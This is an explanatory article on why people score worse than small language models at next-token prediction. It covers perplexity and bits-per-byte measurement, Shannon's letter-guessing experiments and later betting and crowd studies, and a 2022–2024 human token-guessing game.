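# Why People Predict the Next Token Worse Than Small Language Models They Outperform

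## What next-token prediction measures, and the puzzle about people

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text, split into short units called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model on an enormous amount of text so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This task is called next-token prediction, and models of the GPT-2 generation (OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019) were trained only on it.

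People can try the same task, and in experiments published from 2022 on, they do worse than language models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people predict web text one token at a time. The smallest model in the comparison, with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), scored higher than all of them. Yet when a model of that size writes, it wanders off its subject within a paragraph or two. The people it outscored can write a coherent page, follow an argument and answer questions that it gets wrong.

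The comparison is between people and GPT-2 or models of roughly its size, from about a hundred million parameters to a little over a billion. People outperform these models at nearly everything except next-token prediction. The puzzle is why people can be so much better at doing things with text while being worse at predicting it. This puzzle remains even though, by December 2026, people no longer outperform the strongest models at many tasks.

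### Scoring a prediction

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. The usual kind starts from single bytes (the units in which computers store text, one per letter in plain English) and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that appears most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token, usually including the space before them, while rare words stay in pieces. Commas and line breaks are tokens too. GPT-2's vocabulary, the full list of its tokens, has about 50,000 entries. At every position, the model gives each entry a probability, and these probabilities, which add up to 1, form the predictive distribution. Nobody can write out 50,000 probabilities for every word of a web page, so experiments have to estimate people's probabilities indirectly, through guesses, bets or comparisons. This is called elicitation.

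A tokenizer might split the sentence "The kettle is boiling." into five tokens, the last of which is the full stop. A predictor is given "The" and predicts the other four in turn, seeing each actual token before predicting the next. The table shows invented probabilities that two predictors, A and B, gave to each actual token.

| True next token | A's probability | A's cost in bits | B's probability | B's cost in bits |
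|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/131,072 | 17 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| boiling | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | 4 | | 5 |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the predictor's best guess is the true token. Suppose neither A nor B had "kettle" as its best guess after "The", but both guessed "is" and the full stop correctly. At "boiling", A's best guess was "on", to which it gave probability 1/2, while B guessed correctly. A's top-1 accuracy is then 2 out of 4 and B's is 3 out of 4.

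Log loss depends on the probability a predictor gave the true token, whether or not that token was its best guess. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and each further halving adds one more. Log loss is the average over all the tokens, which is 4 bits for A and 5 for B. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the log loss, which is 16 for A and 32 for B. A perplexity of 16 means that A is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

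B guesses better but has the worse log loss, because B gave "kettle" so little probability that three good guesses could not make up for the miss. The penalty for a miss has no upper limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, notes that a model which never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity and can still be arbitrarily capable. A person who is nearly certain of the wrong next word is penalized in the same way. Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure this penalty, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate human perplexity.

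Log loss is also called cross-entropy, pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent, and they do rank predictors on the same text identically, because a lower value of one always means a lower value of the other. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, also equates predictors with compressors. This is almost literally true in the example, where an efficient code built on A's probabilities would store the rest of the sentence in about 16 bits and one built on B's would take about 20.

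### Bits, nats and unlike texts

Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the log-perplexity on OpenAI's published chart is the average negative natural log of the probability given to each true token. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A's 4 bits are 2.77 nats, and B's 5 bits are 3.47. Perplexity is the same in either unit if the base matches, because 2 to the power 4 and e to the power 2.77 are both about 16. Raising 2 to A's loss in nats would give an incorrect perplexity of about 6.8.

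Changing the tokenizer distorts the comparison more, and no constant corrects it. Suppose another tokenizer splits "kettle" and "boiling" into two pieces each, so that there are six tokens to predict. If the new predictor gives the whole string the same probability that A gave it, the total is still 16 bits. But the average drops to 2.67 bits per token and the perplexity to about 6.3, although the predictions are no better. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model reads a language whose script was not in its training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into bytes, the number of tokens rises sharply, and perplexity falls even though the model has no real knowledge of the language.

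The common remedy is to divide by bytes, which belong to the text and do not change with the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a loss in nats per token:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

The part of the kettle sentence after "The" takes up 19 bytes, including spaces, so both tokenizers come out at 16/19, or 0.84 bits per byte. Using bits per byte fixes this example but doesn't make every comparison fair. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models should all score the same, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gets the best bits per byte, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens but more bits for each, and the two effects don't cancel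 out. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks across 85 tokenizers, each with its own 24-layer network trained on the same documents. The strongest correlation, on a set of school mathematics problems, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

Loss also depends on the text being predicted. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, and a low loss on one is little help in predicting the loss on the other. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's series, which covers 13 models on one fixed sample of the company's own code, held out from training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) passes on a worry that even within this series, the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Kaplan (2026) published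 Anthropic's curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Readers could compare its shape with OpenAI's but not its height, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Comparing people with models requires both to predict the same tokens of the same text, so in practice people must work with a tokenizer built for a machine.

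### The part of the loss that nobody can remove

No predictor can reach zero log loss on ordinary text, because writers can continue the same words in different ways. Suppose that half of all texts containing the words "The kettle is" continue with "boiling", a quarter with "on" and a quarter with "empty". An ideal predictor would give exactly those probabilities, and its loss would still be 1 bit half the time and 2 bits the other half, or 1.5 bits on average. This lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the text.

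Predictor A gave "boiling" 1/8, "on" 1/2 and "empty" 1/4, with the remaining 1/8 scattered over other tokens. Its average cost at this position is ½ × 3 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2.25 bits. The 0.75 bits above the floor are its reducible loss, the part that a better predictor could remove. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the predictor's, and the split is

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where H(p, q) is the log loss, H(p) is the entropy of the text, and

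D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log₂ (p(x) ÷ q(x))

with the sum running over every possible next token x. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In words, it is the average number of extra bits that a predictor pays for using the probabilities q in a world that follows p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

Nobody knows p for real text. Most contexts longer than a few words occur only once, so we can't count how they usually continue, and an experiment measures only the sum of entropy and reducible loss. But two predictors face the same entropy on the same tokens, so it cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. If people have a higher log loss than GPT-2 on a passage, the expected difference is all reducible loss. The text contained regularities that the small model turned into probabilities and that people either missed or noticed but could not express as accurate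 probabilities.

Entropy limits top-1 accuracy as well. After "The kettle is", the ideal predictor always guesses "boiling" and is right half the time. People averaged 29% in Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game, which is not comparable to scoring 29% on an exam, where 100% is possible.

### Capability and surface statistics

Capability means success at tasks judged by their result, such as a coherent page, a correct answer, or code that runs. Log loss is a different measure, though the two overlap. Schaeffer and Koyejo show exactly how they overlap on multiple-choice tests. They split the log loss on a correct answer into three parts: the bits for giving any of the listed options, the bits for choosing the right one, and the bits for spelling it out one way rather than another. A test score depends only on the second part. For an untrained model on MMLU, a widely used exam across many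 subjects, the log loss on a correct answer averages about 135 bits, of which 95.5 come from giving any listed option and 40.0 from choosing the right one.

Much of what helps prediction on ordinary web text is surface statistics, meaning regularities of wording, spelling, punctuation, format and word frequency that help a predictor without any need to solve the problem in the text. A sample screen from the second game that Shlegeris and colleagues built shows a local newspaper story that opens with a photo caption. The caption has "Buy Photo" at both ends, left over from a button on the web page. A predictor that has seen thousands of such pages will expect the second "Buy Photo", while a person may never have noticed the first. But the player was asked whether "Prairie" or "Hay" came after "The marketing director for the", in a story with the dateline Maggie Valley. That town is in Haywood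 County, North Carolina, a fact that a model may have stored and most people have not. Many real tokens likewise depend on knowledge that is neither a surface regularity nor a product of reasoning.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so a company can make a model far more useful without changing its published loss. GPT-2 had no post-training, which may explain some of people's lead over it at answering questions, since a base model is as likely to follow a question with another question as with an answer. But the lack of post-training cannot explain the whole lead, because GPT-2 is also bad at continuing a page of prose, which is what a base model learns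 to do.

Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that people predict worse because writing coherently takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires fitting probabilities for all the plausible ones, including those that a particular author happened to prefer. A model therefore spends capacity on features of text that no reader would count towards coherence. The researchers add that web text sometimes requires more knowledge than a person may be able to remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that people may predict worse because models store more facts, and that a predictor that beats people can still be poor at planning.

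Raschka cautions that log-perplexity, or log loss, does not measure success at tasks, but finds it "fascinating" how well it still tracks models' perceived real-world performance. Pachocki wants AI developers to base shared safety standards on it. Both views are awkward for the stronger claim that log loss mostly measures surface statistics, while general competence depends on a small part of the predictive distribution that carries little weight in the average. Veličković (2026) gives this claim some support, with evidence that choosing between models by perplexity does not always pick the more accurate one. Yet on this same measure, a 2019 model that cannot stay on one subject for a page does better than people who can.

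## Letter-guessing experiments since Shannon

Experiments on how well people predict text are much older than tokenizers, and for most of their history they used letters. They began with Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, whose 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* set out to estimate the entropy of English. No machine of the time could predict English well, so Shannon used a person, since anyone who speaks the language knows a great deal about which letters, words and phrases tend to follow which. He wanted to learn about the language, but his result is easily misread as a score for people.

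### The guessing game

Shannon reduced the text to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The subject saw the text up to some point and guessed at the next symbol until they got it right. Shannon recorded the number of guesses, and they moved on to the next symbol. In one sample of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79, two for 8, and more than five for another 8. In a version that allowed only one guess per symbol, most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

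For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed each sample letter by letter, starting with no context and ending with 14 letters. A further test gave the subject 100 letters of context. The subject could use dictionaries and tables of common letters, letter combinations and words. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), the only subject was Shannon's wife, Mary. With 100 letters of context, Mary Shannon guessed the next letter on the first attempt 80 times out of 100 and on the second attempt 7 times. Ten letters took between four and seven guesses, and the remaining three took 9, 12 and 14.

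### From guess counts to entropy

Shannon explained the link between guesses and entropy with an imaginary twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Suppose that the twin has never seen the text and receives only the list of guess counts, such as 1, 1, 5, 1. By guessing at each position until reaching the listed number, the twin can recover the whole text. The list therefore holds all the information in the text, and the entropy of the text cannot exceed the number of bits it takes to store the list. If q₁ is the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on, a code that uses only these shares needs

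upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

bits per letter. Mary Shannon's raw counts at 100 letters of context give 1.24 bits. Shannon first smoothed the counts, because 100 trials are too few to show how often rare outcomes occur, and reported 1.3.

The lower bound is less obvious. Suppose that an ideal predictor needs one guess for three quarters of the letters in some text and two guesses for the rest. Perhaps every letter has a favourite with probability 3/4 and one rival with probability 1/4, in which case the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter. But perhaps half the letters are certain and the other half are a toss-up between two candidates. An ideal predictor would leave exactly the same record of guesses, although the entropy is now only 0.5 bits. Shannon proved that for any given record the entropy is lowest when every letter is an equal choice among some number of candidates, as in the toss-up text.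 This gives

lower bound = Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i

where i runs over the guess numbers. In the invented case only i = 2 contributes, and the result is 2 × ¼ × 1 = 0.5 bits. For Mary Shannon's guesses with 100 letters of context, the bound came to 0.6 bits. With 14 letters of context the two bounds had been 1.2 and 2.1, so the longer context helped a great deal.

The upper bound holds for any guesser, because poor guessing only makes the list take more space to store, but the lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser. Suppose every letter of a text is certain, so its entropy is zero, but a careless subject needs two guesses a quarter of the time. The formula again gives a lower bound of 0.5 bits, which is above the true entropy. Shannon acknowledged the problem but was fairly confident of both figures, because rough calculations suggested that the lower bound was loose enough to more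 than offset human error.

### Betting on the next letter

Shannon's game records the order of a person's guesses and nothing about confidence. Somebody who is certain that U follows Q gets the same count as somebody who slightly prefers it. In 1978 Thomas Cover and R. C. King replaced the guesses with bets. A subject starts with a capital of 1 and divides all of it among the 27 symbols. Money on the right symbol pays 27 for 1, and the rest is lost. If b₁ is the fraction of the capital that was on the right symbol at the first step, b₂ at the second, and so on, the capital after n steps is

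Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

and Cover and King's estimate of the entropy in bits per letter is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ Sₙ

The 27s cancel, leaving the average of −log₂ b, which is the subject's log loss when the bets are read as probabilities. A subject who always bets half the capital on the right symbol multiplies it by 13.5 at every step, so the estimate is 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) gives the theorem behind the method, which is that on a long enough text, no betting strategy can push the estimate below the entropy rate (the entropy per letter given unlimited context).

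Twelve subjects bet on 75 letters of *Jefferson the Virginian*, and their individual estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Two subjects who bet on 220 characters of a psychology book reached 1.26 and 1.30. Cover and King also combined the twelve subjects' bets in a weighted average, and this committee reached 1.25 bits, better than its best member. Combining helps because a subject who bets almost nothing on the right letter loses heavily, but someone else on the committee has usually bet more on it. Tune's lecture notes, *Information Theory and Networks* (2013), give 1.34 bits for the same book, which is the formula's result for the average of the twelve final capitals. The best bettor won so much more than the others that this average is about a twelfth of that bettor's capital, and dividing by 12 adds log₂ 12 ÷ 75, or about 0.05 bits, to 1.29.

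A bettor is well calibrated if letters given a probability of 80% turn up 80% of the time. Poor calibration raises the estimate, because bets b that differ from the true probabilities p add a penalty of D(p ‖ b) to the entropy. Suppose that the favourite letter has a true probability of 98%, and a cautious subject puts 80% of the capital on it and spreads the other 20% over the remaining letters in the right proportions. This caution adds 0.22 bits per letter to the estimate in the betting game, but it would add nothing in Shannon's game, because the subject still ranks the letters in the right order. Overconfidence can be worse, since a subject who puts nothing on the letter that turns up loses all the capital and the estimate becomes infinite. Mahoney argues in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that people habitually give unlikely events too much probability,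 which also explains why they buy lottery tickets and insurance, and that Cover and King's method therefore overestimates entropy.

Shannon's upper bound relies on the experimenter to calibrate the subject's guesses. It equals the log loss of a bettor who always puts 80% on the first guess, 7% on the second and so on, using percentages that the experimenter works out after the game. It also ignores anything the subject knows about which guesses are more likely to be right. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly objects to treating the game as language modelling, because the guesser's goal is to name the right letter, while a language model has to estimate probabilities.

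### Hundreds of guessers online

Other small groups did worse than Mary Shannon. Ren and colleagues list a 1968 experiment in which two subjects reached 1.63 and 1.67 bits with 100 letters of context, and a 1998 experiment in which eight participants ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits with 32 letters. To get a more reliable estimate, they recruited 683 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and collected predictions for 172,954 letters. They also tried the betting game, but most subjects quit before the end, so the researchers relied on Shannon's version.

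The text consisted of 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Each subject started at the first letter of a sentence and had as many guesses as the sentence had characters, so most ran out of guesses before the end. The first guess was right less than 20% of the time at the first letter, more than half the time at the second, and nearly 80% of the time at the hundredth, close to Mary Shannon's rate.

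Ren and colleagues calculated Shannon's upper bound at every position up to the 70th, beyond which too few subjects remained. The lowest value was 1.41 bits. To estimate what unlimited context would give, they fitted the curve

F(n) = A × n^(β−1) + h

to the bounds, where n is the position in the sentence, β is less than 1, and h is the level at which the curve flattens out. With all the sessions included, h was 1.39. But an online worker may be careless, may not be fluent in English, or may look up the sentence. Ren and colleagues therefore dropped every session that ended before the 70th letter, ranked the others by the average number of guesses per letter, and kept the best 1,000. Fitting the curve again gave their final figure of 1.22 bits.

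They also repeated the analysis on random subsets of the sessions to see how much the size of the experiment matters. With 100 sessions, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 1.12 to 1.47 bits. The average was 1.34, compared with 1.41 for 1,000 sessions, because a small sample tends to miss the rare letters that take many guesses. Shannon's 1.3, which is based on 100 trials, may be too low for the same reason.

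Selecting sessions by score keeps lucky guessers as well as careful ones. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) show how much this can change the result. They had 184 volunteers guess letters in Ukrainian news sentences after seeing the first 70 characters, and first discarded 30 sessions that were improbably good. The remaining sessions gave an upper bound of 1.83 bits. Dropping the worst half of these lowered it to 1.38, dropping the worst 65% gave the published 1.20, and dropping the worst 90% would have given 0.33. They chose 65% partly because it gave one of the narrowest confidence intervals, and partly because they thought volunteers were less committed than paid workers.

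Filtering makes sense for estimating entropy, since better guessers give a tighter bound, but it is misleading as a description of people. The unfiltered figures, about 1.4 bits in English and 1.8 in Ukrainian, are closer to what an ordinary participant achieved, although they include some people who were hardly trying.

### When machines passed people

For decades researchers assumed that people predicted text better than machines did. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, trained a model on 583 million words to predict each word from the two before it. On a standard collection of American prose, the model needed 1.75 bits per character, while the ordinary Unix compression program needed 4.43. They thought people probably predict English better than their model, whose basic idea they called "almost moronic". A few years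 later Kontoyiannis began a paper by asking what makes humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy.

Much of that gap came from unequal conditions. In *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, Teahan and Cleary (1996) used PPM, a compression method that predicts each character from counts of what has followed the last few characters before. They reduced the text to Shannon's 27 symbols and trained the program on the rest of Malone's six-volume Jefferson biography. The program needed 1.49 bits per character on the last chapter of Shannon's book, and 1.46 after they added Jefferson's own writings to the training text. It needed 1.73 on the passage that Cover and King's subjects had bet on. At least one of those subjects did worse, at 1.90, even though the program had no information about grammar or meaning beyond what letter counts contain.

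At the end of the 1990s, Mahoney claimed that predicting text as well as a person is "equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". Mahoney was unsure whether some models had already reached that level, because the estimate of human performance was too vague. To narrow it down, Mahoney ran Shannon's game with a small neural network, ranking the possible next characters by the network's probabilities and counting the rank of the correct character as the number of guesses. Because the network's log loss was known, Mahoney could see where it fell between Shannon's two bounds. On a Thomas Hardy novel, it was 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper after 10,000 characters, and 62% of the way after 731,000. Mahoney assumed that the fraction for natural language would be below 60%, and concluded that the entropy of English is at most about 1.1 bits.

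Neural networks passed the best human figures in 2018, when one reached 1.12 bits per character, and in 2019, when Transformer-XL reached 1.08 on Wikipedia text reduced to 27 symbols. Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that people may not be able to beat machines at guessing letters, but noted that Transformer-XL used several hundred characters of context and that its score came from its actual probabilities, while the human scores came from guess counts. The people and the models were also tested on different texts.

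Lavreniuk and colleagues removed two of these differences by testing models on the same Ukrainian sentences as people, with no context from outside the sentence. The sentences came from articles newer than the models' training data. Google's open Gemma 3 models scored from 0.98 bits per character with 1 billion parameters down to 0.72 with 27 billion. The best third of the human sessions scored 1.20. The comparison still isn't exact, because the models read text with punctuation and capitals, and the human figure is an upper bound from guess counts. If the people's own probabilities had placed them 60% of the way between the two published bounds, as Mahoney's reasoning would suggest, the best third of the sessions would have scored about 0.96 bits, roughly level with the smallest model and well behind the largest. Even this estimate favors people, because Lavreniuk and colleagues used a looser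 formula for the lower bound than Shannon did. On Mary Shannon's raw counts, their formula gives 0.41 bits, while Shannon's gives 0.65.

| Year | Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | One person, guessing | *Jefferson the Virginian* | 0.6 to 1.3 (bounds on entropy) |
| 1978 | Twelve people, betting | 75 letters of the same book | 1.29 to 1.90 |
| 1978 | The same twelve, combined | The same 75 letters | 1.25 |
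| 1992 | Three-word model | American prose, full character set | 1.75 |
| 1996 | PPM compressor | The 1978 betting passage | 1.73 |
| 2019 | Best 1,000 online sessions | *Wall Street Journal* | 1.22 (upper bound) |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | Wikipedia, 27 symbols | 1.08 |
| 2026 | Best 35% of volunteer sessions | Ukrainian news | 1.20 (upper bound) |
| 2026 | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | The same Ukrainian news | 0.98 to 0.72 |

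Mahoney's claim has not held up. By 2019 machines could predict letters about as well as the best human subjects, yet people still wrote more coherently than GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year. The claim assumed that people use their full understanding when they predict text, and that a machine would therefore need the same understanding to match them. Early compressors that used only letter counts had already matched some of the human bettors, which gave reason to doubt this assumption.

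Recent estimates are lower still. *Know Your Limits* (2025) quotes 0.85 bits per byte for transformer-based compression of Wikipedia, against 2.58 for gzip, a common compression program. *Nacrith* (2026) describes a compressor that uses a language model to reduce *Alice in Wonderland* to 0.92 bits per byte. CMIX, which combines more than 2,000 simpler models, reduces it to 1.63. The 0.92 figure may be misleadingly low, because the language model's training data very probably included such a famous book.

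Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters depends on context length. With 100 characters of context, the loss was within Shannon's bounds. On web pages it kept falling out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off, but on poetry it seemed to flatten. On one interpretation of these curves, the randomness left in a text whose general character is already clear must be less than half a bit per character. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg had argued from Shannon's own data that the entropy rate of English is zero, which implies that enough context would make the next letter certain. Dębowski finds that implication dubious, though neither Scheibner and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues can rule it out.

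### From bits per letter to perplexity per token

To compare Shannon's figures with a language model's perplexity, we need the average length of a token. A round figure for English is 4.5 characters. Scheibner and colleagues measured between 4.65 and 4.79 on web pages, depending on the tokenizer, and between 3.6 and 4.2 on poetry. At 4.5 characters, the conversion is

0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7 bits per token, and 2^2.7 ≈ 6.5

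1.3 × 4.5 = 5.85 bits per token, and 2^5.85 ≈ 58

so Shannon's range corresponds to a per-token perplexity of about 7 to 60. The top of the range is sensitive to token length, and at 4.79 characters it rises to 75. The same uncertainty affects conversions in the other direction. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a model loss of 2.56 nats per token and finds it consistent with Shannon's 1 bit per character, assuming three to four characters per token. At 4.5 characters, it would be 0.82 bits.

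The multiplication is exact for a predictor whose probabilities are consistent, because the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its letters, each given the letters before it. People's predictions may not be consistent in this way. Someone who would never think of "kettle" after "The" may recognize it at once after "The ket". Guessing letter by letter gives people hints in the middle of a word that they would not get when guessing whole tokens, so a perplexity converted from letters probably makes them look better at predicting tokens than they are. Shannon's text also lacked capitals, digits and punctuation, all of which a language model has to predict.

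Shannon's bounds are on the entropy of English, the loss of an ideal predictor with 100 letters of context, so reading 7 to 60 as a person's perplexity is a more basic mistake. A person's loss can be any amount above the entropy, but not below it. If the entropy were 1 bit per letter, one person's loss might be 1.3 bits and another's 3. Even 0.6 bits is not a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy, since Shannon proved that bound only for ideal guessing. As Teahan and Cleary recount, Cover and King called it a "lower bound to an upper bound".

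Cover and King's bets come closer to measuring how well people predict, because they yield each subject's own log loss. At 4.5 characters per token, the range from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character becomes a perplexity of about 56 to 375. Shlegeris and colleagues report a perplexity of about 29 for GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest model in their guessing game, on held-out text from the mixed collection it was trained on. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but 29 is well inside Shannon's range and better than all twelve bettors. Shannon's figures are therefore compatible with people being worse than a very small model. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity on tokens directly and also concluded that people are worse.

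## People guessing one token at a time

It is hard to infer how well people predict tokens from how well they predict letters. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, the human figures in circulation put people well ahead of the model, but those figures did not come from Shannon's game or its successors. Shlegeris and colleagues traced them and found no measurement of people predicting ordinary text behind any of them.

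### Earlier figures for human perplexity

In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, Steve Omohundro showed a slide listing a per-word perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. GPT-3's score is for the Penn Tree Bank, a standard test collection, but the human figure is for another, the One Billion Word benchmark. Shlegeris and colleagues consider this mismatch a small problem, because GPT-2 does only slightly worse on the One Billion Word benchmark than on the Penn Tree Bank.

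They consider the other problem fatal. The slide took its figure of 12 from a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, who had people rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) rather than predict words. The score was the number of sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0. Shen and colleagues knew both this score and the perplexity for language models, so they fit a cubic polynomial relating the two. They then extended the curve to the human score and read off the perplexity there.

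The best model in the data was a small LSTM, a kind of network that transformers such as GPT-2 have since replaced, so the human score lay far beyond the last data point. A cubic that fits its data well can take almost any value outside their range. A better curve would not have fixed the method, which assumes that people and models all follow the same curve. If they did, whoever writes more human-sounding sentences would also predict better, and GPT-2 gives reason to doubt this.

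The figure also looks too good compared with the older experiments. A perplexity of 12 is 3.6 bits per word, or about 0.65 bits per character if a word and its space average 5.5 characters. The best of Cover and King's twelve bettors scored 1.29 bits per character.

The other human figure came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, has a table that gives people a perplexity of "~1–2" on a test called LAMBADA, against 8.6 for GPT-2, and cites no source. In LAMBADA the reader has to guess the last word of a passage, and the test's makers kept only passages whose last word people had managed to guess after reading the whole passage. People do well on it by design. The same table credits them with an accuracy above 95%, which is enough to produce a perplexity in the stated range. Suppose that a reader gives the best guess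 a probability of 95%, is right 95% of the time, and spreads the other 5% evenly over a thousand words. The average loss is

0.95 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1,000 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.78 bits

and the perplexity is about 1.7. Shlegeris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI made an educated guess from the way LAMBADA was put together. The guess may well be right for LAMBADA, but it can't be carried over to web pages, where nobody has removed the words that people fail to guess. For the five collections of running text in its table, including the Penn Tree Bank, OpenAI entered the human perplexity or bits per character as "unknown".

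### The guessing game

Shlegeris, Roger and Chan first reported their measurement in a 2022 post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. They published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, with Euan McLean as a fourth author.

In the game, which ran on a website, players saw the beginning of a passage, typed the token they thought most likely to come next, and then saw the true token before guessing again. Unlike Mary Shannon, they had only one try at each position, so the game gives a top-1 accuracy but no estimate of entropy.

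The passages came from the held-out part of OpenWebText, an open imitation of the dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI built the original from web pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. The text is therefore ordinary web writing that somebody found worth sharing, and it includes leftover text from buttons and captions.

Sixty people made a total of 18,530 guesses. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory that ran the experiment, and the others belonged to a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They earned $30 an hour, which did not reward accuracy, but the 2022 post describes some of the Redwood players as very motivated and expresses doubt that weak participants explained the result.

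The players guessed right 29% of the time. The 38 people who made at least 50 guesses were right 30% of the time, so the low average isn't due to people who gave up early. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time on the same text. The earlier version, a 2022 post, gave the same human figures but put GPT-3 at 49%.

GPT-Neo-125M, the small model that outscored every player, has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. The smallest model in the 2022 post was Fairseq-125M, which is the same size, and one player beat it. But that player guessed only 70 tokens, few enough that luck alone could easily move the score by five or six percentage points.

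The human average agrees with the few earlier studies of whole words. Goldstein and colleagues' podcast study found that people guessed 28% of words correctly. In 1997, Owens and colleagues found 26% for eight people filling in missing words, although those people could also see the words after the gap.

### Missing characters and familiar pages

The website offered no way to type a line break or any other token that looks blank on the screen. It also couldn't accept part of a character, which can be a token when the vocabulary is built from bytes, because an unusual symbol may take several bytes and be split across tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues left out the 6.3% of questions whose right answer was one of these tokens. Counting all of them as wrong would lower the human average to about 27%. Counting all of them as correct would raise it to about 33%, still far below GPT-3, so the exclusion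 did not create the gap.

A more worrying possibility is that the models had been trained on the passages. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a large public dataset that may contain some of the pages used in the game. If memorization had raised their scores much, they should do better on the Pile's training text than on its held-out text. Shlegeris and colleagues compared the two using the first 256 tokens of randomly chosen passages. GPT-Neo-125M was right 48.1% of the time on training text and 48.3% on held-out text, GPT-Neo-1.3B 54.5% and 54.7%, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, 57.9% and 58.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so there is no sign of an advantage on training text.

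An average like this could hide a few widely copied pages that a model has memorized, and the check did not include GPT-3. But the claim about small models doesn't depend on GPT-3's results, and a 125-million-parameter network can store the least text word for word.

### Whole words

The players' unfamiliarity with tokens is a stronger objection. Suppose the vocabulary has no entry for "kettle" and stores it as "ket" and "tle". A player who correctly guesses "kettle" and types the whole word gets no credit. At the next position, the player can see "ket" and knows how the word ends, but must still choose between "t", "tl" and "tle". The website helped by refusing strings that were not tokens, but players still couldn't tell which of several valid tokens the tokenizer had used. Language models don't have this problem because all their training text was split into tokens in the same way.

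Shlegeris and colleagues did not examine this in the 2022 post. For the published paper, they repeated the analysis on tokens that correspond to whole words. They kept a token if it was a space followed only by letters and the next token also started with a space. The second condition removes the beginnings of longer words, but also complete words directly before a comma or full stop. About 62% of the tokens met both conditions.

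The gap between people and models is considerably smaller on these tokens, but that can't be because people predict them very well. The players' accuracy on whole words would be only about 47% even if all their correct guesses in the game had been on whole words, and some were surely on commas and full stops.

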